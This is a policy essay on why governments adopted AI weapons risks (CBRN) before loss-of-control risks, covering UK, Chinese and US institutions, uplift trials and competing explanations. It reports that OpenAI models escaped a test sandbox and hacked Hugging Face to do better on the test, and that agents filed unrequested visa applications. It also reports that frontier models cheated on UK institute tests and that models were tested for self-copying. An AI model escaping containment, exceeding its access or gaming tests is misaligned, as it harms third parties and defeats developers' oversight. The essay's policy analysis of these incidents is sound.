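In March 2024 Gladstone AI published an action plan that the State Department's nonproliferation bureau had paid it to write. The plan presented weaponisation and loss of control as the two main categories of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and proposed a new federal agency to regulate the largest training runs. It was one of the first American documents to give both dangers equal weight. But it carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and it did not lead the State Department to take on loss of control.

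Britain made a research body, UK AISI, responsible for work on loss of control. The institute, part of the science ministry, studies ways to keep an uncooperative model under control and funds outside work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In 2025 it published tests of whether models could copy themselves to new machines and keep running there. In July 2026 it reported that every frontier model in a set of tests had cheated or tried to, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). Its budget is about $88 million a year, against roughly $10 million for CAISI. This is the most substantial government work on the subject, but the institute has no statutory power to compel a developer to hand over a model or shut one down.

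South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, is also a research body. Its remit includes loss of control, technical flaws and human misuse.

China took a different route, through its system for handling disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that require monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025, the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set four levels of severity. The committee's safety framework covers both weapons of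 mass destruction and loss of control, and in 2025 the committee added preventing loss of control as a principle.

China thus had a phased procedure that included AI before the United States had anything similar. But the framework is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that the rules companies must follow deal mainly with illegal content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities, with a response to each result fixed in advance. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and the social enterprise Concordia AI have drafted a voluntary version, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, including some for loss of control. An emergency plan that lists AI security may help officials know whom to contact, but they would still need someone who can recognise a model that is deceiving its operators.

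### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed the attack, and the models apparently carried it out to do better on the test. CNAS called it the first publicly known incident of its kind and reports that the models reached only limited internal datasets and login credentials. The attack was probably a deviation on Apollo's scale.

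Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, repaired the flaws and reported the attack to law enforcement, so it first reached the government as a cybercrime. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. Players in RAND's exercise had asked for rapid attribution, but in this first real case even the models' operator could not provide it. No agency could have helped, because the government did not oversee models that companies used only internally. Trump's June order did not fill that gap, because it provides for voluntary review before a public release, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains.

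More cases followed. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Wasil and colleagues had imagined worried employees who did not know which official to contact. In 2026, OpenAI employees told reporters that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

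The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) became involved through consumer protection. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was investigating AI companies over alleged rogue-AI incidents, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or cause them substantial and unjustified harm, and it has long used this power against firms with careless data security. The same power could apply to a developer that promised to contain its models and failed. The FTC is used to investigating companies after the fact, but it has no tradition of containing a system that is still running.

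The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises the founding memorandum, dated 13 October. The task force, which includes the FBI and the National Security Division, will coordinate criminal and civil cases across the department and recommend enforcement priorities. The memorandum describes the danger as misuse by hostile states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. No such user was involved in July, when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's computers without OpenAI intending it. The main federal law against hacking depends largely on whether somebody intended to enter a computer without permission.

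The White House preferred a third category, product responsibility. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (interview reported by MeriTalk). This approach can apply even when there is no human attacker, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without intending harm.

Yet product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which injured people enforce by suing. This approach suits a deviation with an identifiable victim, and the prospect of damages may make developers more careful. A lawsuit would come much too late in a bounded loss of control, and after a strict one nobody would be left to file one. Legal experts also warn that neither product liability nor anti-hacking laws were designed for AI models, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals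 how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

Townhall defends using existing laws against concrete harms and objects to creating a new bureaucracy for hypothetical ones. That argument was weaker after July, because there was then a concrete harm that three existing legal routes each covered only in part.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controlling their models. Clayton chairs it. The three vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, a former investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who runs the government's personnel office.

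Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The Force reports to the President and his chief of staff. None of its four leaders runs an agency whose main work is testing AI models or containing runaway software.

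The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started the 120-day period for its report to the President. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027 and will cover risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of overregulation. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also commissioned a study from the President's council of science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Loss of control thus got its own heading alongside the older dangers. Biden's 2023 order had not assigned it to any agency with a deadline.

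The leaders divided the practical work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run the group that follows up the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. Kupor has talked mostly about enforcement. He told The News International that the Force would focus more on setting standards for developers under existing criminal and civil law than on assessing what frontier models can do. He also wants the government to be able to check companies' claims for itself, perhaps alongside outside auditors who report to company boards, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

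Clayton described incident reporting as a central priority, and one question in the charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but at that point there was no general federal reporting duty for them to enforce. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, Stan writes, citing Bloomberg's account from the White House. Under Michael's system, the government would learn of problems sooner than it did in July, when it heard from the victim. The system would still depend on developers noticing the problem, which took OpenAI about a week.

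The Force has acted on at least one case. Clayton said that after the visa applications came to light, officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and prevent a repeat. This was sensible, and it required no legal power because Anthropic had strong reasons to cooperate.

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the deadlines they set. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for ensuring that its models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee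 review their compliance, so the boards may be reviewing standards that are only days old. The phrase about unexpected access describes what happened in July and is the closest the federal government has come to a testable condition for loss of control. However, each company will decide what counts as unexpected, and the companies agreed to no penalty.

Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force can replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by legislation, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would be a public-relations exercise. The dates set in December partly address Gottheimer's concern. Trahan's objection is harder to address because the Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton has cited the Securities and Exchange Commission,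 which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve as models of risk management. Congress gave both agencies permanent staff and the power to examine firms without their consent.

Trump also gave the Force two jobs that may conflict, keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting Americans. Kupor has argued against slowing development, saying rival countries would carry on. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of jobs, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate regulator, largely because critics no longer trusted one body to do both.

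The Force is better described as a coordinator than as a responsible agency. It can call the right people together, ask companies for information and recommend that somebody take charge. If a developer lost control of a system tomorrow, Clayton would probably be the first official to hear of it, which is an improvement on July. He would then have to find out which agency could order a data centre to disconnect its machines, who had technicians who could recognise the system on other networks, and whether anyone had rehearsed the operation.

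The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, proposed in Congress, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control incidents are. This would give the subject to a permanent department, which also includes the nuclear weapons laboratories.

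## Whether existing institutions explain the difference

In 2023 several American departments had plans and staff for a CBRN threat, but none had them for an AI system outside its developer's control. This fits the claim that governments act first where offices already exist. Four other explanations could also account for why governments adopted CBRN first. CBRN weapons may be graver and easier to picture, AI's help with them may be easier to measure, influential people may have warned of them first, and a malicious user may be convenient to blame. Telling the five explanations apart requires cases where they predict different outcomes.

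### A danger that officials could picture

A biological weapon could kill more people than almost anything else one person might do with a computer's help. COVID-19 led to nearly 29 million estimated deaths, and CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) notes that a more lethal or contagious virus would have killed far more people. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes a hypothetical plague that one determined person creates with minimal training, a scenario ministers can understand without a technical briefing.

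Timing also helped. Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for disasters that suddenly give an old worry priority. In 2023 the pandemic was a recent memory for everyone in office. Steph Guerra, the former White House biosecurity official, told RAND that it struck about six months after she entered government and led her to focus her career on preventing the next one. The pandemic thus increased fear of biological threats and drew some of the people who later worked on AI into biosecurity.

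Officials may also have had classified reasons. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a former technology director at the National Security Council, told a Senate subcommittee that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls". According to CNAS, he was referring to attempts by non-state actors to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. Nobody without a clearance can check this, but such attempts would have given governments a reason to worry whether or not they had a weapons office.

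Severity alone would have put loss of control of AI first, because its worst outcome is human extinction. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biology because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. But he introduces loss of control with the words "more speculatively", and his examples of what an escaped system might do are creating a bioweapon and launching a cyberattack. People who worry about losing control of AI often describe the harm in terms of older dangers.

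The explanation therefore has to be about harm that officials can picture, and institutions make terrorist attacks easier to picture by having officials rehearse them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used for national planning involved terrorism.

### What the uplift trials measured

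Researchers can safely run laboratory trials of uplift with volunteers, but nobody can safely test an AI system's escape. A government that wants a testable condition would therefore start with weapons, regardless of which institutions it already had.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic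 sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the comparison is almost uninformative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey of forecasters and experts, whose forecasts of 12 and 27 per cent were also too high. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

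The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten in every hundred novices would succeed with the internet alone, the best guess is about 14 with AI, and the plausible range is seven to 26. In growing human cells, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet-only group, and they did so about six days sooner. AI users also got further through the steps of most tasks. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' trust in AI fell over the weeks.

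A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND researchers weakens some readers' view that the result proves hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't teach, keeps novices away from biological weapons. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the volunteers' notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA. The original scoring credited 56 of 60 AI users with a correct choice, but the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did. Much of the failure came before anyone needed hands-on skill, and the models' bad advice contributed to it.

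Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, but better advice does not necessarily make novices more successful. Models from mid-2025 appear to have given novices modest help at most, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has reported results yet.

Tests done on a computer show much larger gains from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Anthropic's trials showed a similar pattern. *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), an article on the Brazilian news site Último Segundo, reports that a 2024 experiment on basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later test, volunteers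 had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors.

The newest trial is also one of the weakest. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November test in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some using the company's new model and others using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company concluded that neither offers material help. The test cannot establish that, because it had only a handful of volunteers and one large outlier. It also compared two AI models with each other, so it gives little evidence of what either adds to an ordinary search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

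Measurement came too late to explain what governments did. Biden signed his order in October 2023, before any of these trials. Three leading developers had also switched on biological safeguards by the end of August 2025, when Hong's volunteers were still at work or had just finished. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, defends that order of events in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*. He writes that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules and that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need. The expectation that somebody could measure the risk could still have influenced officials in 2023.

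How well a danger can be measured also depends partly on who funds the measurement, and some of the evidence exists because institutions had already decided that the subject mattered. The funders of Hong's trial included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work. In October 2026 Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test developed with the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Britain's AI Security Institute has a Chem-Bio team whose findings go to UK officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

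Biological risk is also harder to measure than the percentages suggest. Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", because an attacker would still have to get materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Researchers have limited measurements of single steps. They have far fewer useful measurements for loss of control, but the difference is one of degree.

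### Who raised the alarm

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two or three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Anthropic published an account of its biological testing the same week. That September Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, was reported to fear that only a "small window" remained before AI transformed bioterrorism. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris warned that AI-made bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. CNAS, which collects these statements, judged in 2024 that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal.

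Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, responded to the warning by promising stronger safeguards for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. It named bioweapons as the first area for testing. Later company frameworks used much the same comparison, as does California's law. This is a strong case that advocates influenced the choice, since a few people with access to senators and prime ministers had described a specific danger, given a date by which it might arrive and drafted the rule.

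But many of the same people were also warning about loss of control. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's first policy promised the same stronger safeguards for models with early signs of autonomy. Amodei told the senators that autonomous systems were a longer-term danger, which may have made that warning seem less urgent. Still, officials heard both warnings from the same people in the same year, and Biden's order set dedicated tasks and deadlines only for the weapons danger.

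In the securitisation theory of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, an issue becomes a matter of security when a speaker presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that it justifies exceptional measures. Audiences accept this more readily when the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things they already fear. For the two AI dangers, the speakers and audience overlapped heavily and the claimed stakes were similar, but the dangers differed in how closely they resembled earlier threats. The anthrax letters had killed people in 2001, while runaway machines were known only from films.

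The memory of past attacks partly supports the institutional explanation. A weapons office preserves that memory and employs people who recognise a new version of the same threat. But voters also remember the anthrax and sarin attacks, and would have done so without a WMD Directorate at the FBI.

### A convenient culprit

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people present problems to governments with stories about who caused them, and that the choice of story decides who must pay or change. The story of a terrorist using a chatbot suits nearly everyone, because politicians can promise to stop terrorists without opposing a popular industry, and companies can ban the user, install a filter and keep selling the model. When an AI system slips out of control, however, the obvious party to blame is its developer, and the obvious remedy is to build it differently or more slowly.

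The founding memorandum of the Justice Department's 2026 task force described the danger as misuse by criminals and hostile states, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face unprompted. This shows the appeal of focusing on misuse, which also suits some developers more than others. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap, so a rule against helping terrorists is hardest on companies that publish their weights. Companies that run their models on their own servers, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do, can promise to monitor users.

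The resulting laws count against this explanation because they do not leave the burden on the user. California's law requires developers to write safety frameworks and fines them for breaking their own promises. The companies had also drawn attention to loss of control themselves, which would be odd if they wanted to keep blame away from their products. No public document shows an official or an executive choosing CBRN because it shifted blame elsewhere. The motive is plausible, but it may better explain why duties on developers stayed light than why governments chose CBRN first.

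### Five cases

In the table, "yes" means that someone relying on that explanation alone would have expected the outcome. The entries are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Outcome | Existing institutions | Gravity | Measurability | Advocacy | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official lists include nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Nuclear only | No | No | Yes |
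| Governments adopt cyber quickly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The EU requires tests for manipulation and Washington does not | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| The EU Code includes loss of control | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CBRN wording outlasts the CWMD Office | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Radiological weapons are the best test of how much the label itself influenced policy. A dirty bomb would probably kill few people. The published trials with volunteers and the famous warnings of 2023 were about biology, and nobody prominent was campaigning about chatbots and radioactive material. Yet Biden's order, the EU Code and the three state laws all cover radiological weapons, because the established CBRN category includes them. Anthropic similarly ran its trials on biology, then activated safeguards against misuse for all four kinds of weapon.

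The case of nuclear weapons is less clear. They are grave enough to appear on any list, and the government's secret tests may have given officials evidence that the public lacks. But if Khlaaf is right that Claude had no nuclear secrets to reveal, even that evidence was weak. People drafting company thresholds also tended to drop nuclear and radiological weapons, as did the Seoul ministers. The inherited category seems to determine which dangers appear in a general list, but the difficulty of testing matters more once someone has to write a condition.

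Cyber risk fits almost every explanation, so it helps little in choosing between institutions and measurability. The National Security Agency and CISA already existed, testers can run hacking exercises on isolated computers, and hackers are easy to portray as villains. The move to a hacking-only federal review in 2026 is more useful. Cyber agencies and weapons offices had both existed throughout, so their existence alone cannot explain the change. The evidence from Mythos was new, although the weapons side had also lost staff and its DHS office.

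Manipulation is a better test of the explanations. Researchers can measure persuasion by showing volunteers different messages and then asking what they believe, and a malicious user can easily exploit it. If ease of measurement or ease of misuse explained which risks governments adopted, we would expect the same result on both sides of the Atlantic. The EU made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory of its Code must assess. The European Commission already supervised large online platforms for risks to elections and public debate under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, so the EU had officials working on the subject and legal terms for it.

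Washington had offices that dealt with foreign propaganda, but they were politically vulnerable. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center close in December 2024, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence two months later. Many Republicans saw such work as censorship, and the First Amendment limits what any office could do about persuasion by Americans. These closures appear to support the institutional explanation, but they also show that politics partly determines which offices exist. A country hostile to official judgements about speech will have neither the office nor the AI rule, so the missing office may not be what prevents the rule.

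The EU Code includes loss of control even though no weapons bureau backed it, which counts against the strong version of the institutional claim. Advocacy explains its inclusion better, since Yoshua Bengio helped draft the Code. The EU did have an AI Office to receive the reports, but that office was new and responsible for every risk, so it cannot explain why the drafters chose this one.

Existing institutions matter more after a text has named the danger. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against hypothetical scenarios. In biological and cyber scenarios, several of these capabilities could draw on existing arrangements without special preparation. Responses to loss of control and concentration of power could draw much less on what governments already had. Some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities,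 so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. The researchers did the rating themselves, scored each capability at most twice, and describe their results as tentative. They also measured readiness to respond rather than early adoption. Still, theirs is the most direct comparison available, and its results are consistent with the institutional claim.

Their paper also identifies a rule that could keep a new danger off an official list, however severe it is. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. A danger will be hard to include if experts cannot agree on its timing and probability, whereas the likelihood of a familiar kind of terrorist attack can be estimated from past attacks. The forms and cut-offs a government uses, as well as its offices, can therefore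 shape which dangers get its attention.

The last case is the survival of CBRN policy after Congress broke up the CWMD Office in April 2026. Illinois enacted a law with the CBRN clause that summer. In November the American government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to the headline of a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. An explanation that depends on that one office cannot account for these measures. A defender could answer that "institutions" includes treaties, statutes, acronyms and people who change jobs, as Guerra did. The answer has merit, but if every trace of past weapons policy counts as an institution, no outcome could count against the theory.

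Some institutions were themselves created because of concern about AI. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Recent records make it clear that the concern came before the laboratory, but a historian who looked only at the 2030s might conclude that AI policy covered biology because Britain had such a laboratory.

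### What documents could settle

The cases suggest that existing institutions explain less of the difference than is popularly claimed. Institutions probably led governments to adopt CBRN dangers sooner, grouped those dangers into four categories, and made it easier to assign tasks and prepare responses. But governments do not seem to have needed them to name a danger or attach a condition to it. Biology became the leading worry at least as much because of the pandemic and a few well-placed advocates as because of existing institutions.

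Timing provides little further evidence about which explanation is right. There are five cases for five explanations, and the cases are not independent. New York copied much of California's wording, companies borrowed from one another's frameworks, and some of the same experts advised several governments, so what looks like repeated confirmation may be one decision spreading. The weapons offices also predate everything else in this account, so they would have come first whether or not they caused the outcome.

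The drafting history of Executive Order 14110 would be the most useful evidence. If an early draft contained a task on AI evading human control, and drafters removed it because no department would take it, the institutional explanation would be much stronger. A comment that nobody knew how to test for the danger would support the measurability explanation. If no one ever proposed such a task, the explanation is probably whom the White House was listening to. Departments' comments on the drafts would also show whether weapons offices asked for AI work or were assigned it. Callahan's account suggests that her office did a little of both.

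Some of the evidence in Europe is public. The Commission released successive drafts of its Code. The first, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the final list of four required risks leaves it out. Comparing the drafts with submissions from companies, governments and campaigners would show who argued for each change, though the submissions are harder to obtain.

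Researchers could start now by interviewing the people who drafted the policy in 2023, the officials who were given tasks under it, and the company staff who briefed them. Interviewers should question each person separately about particular paragraphs, because people who worked on a policy tend to remember it as a response to the evidence. Biden's White House records don't open to public requests until January 2030, and the law allows him to keep some of them, including confidential advice, closed until 2037.
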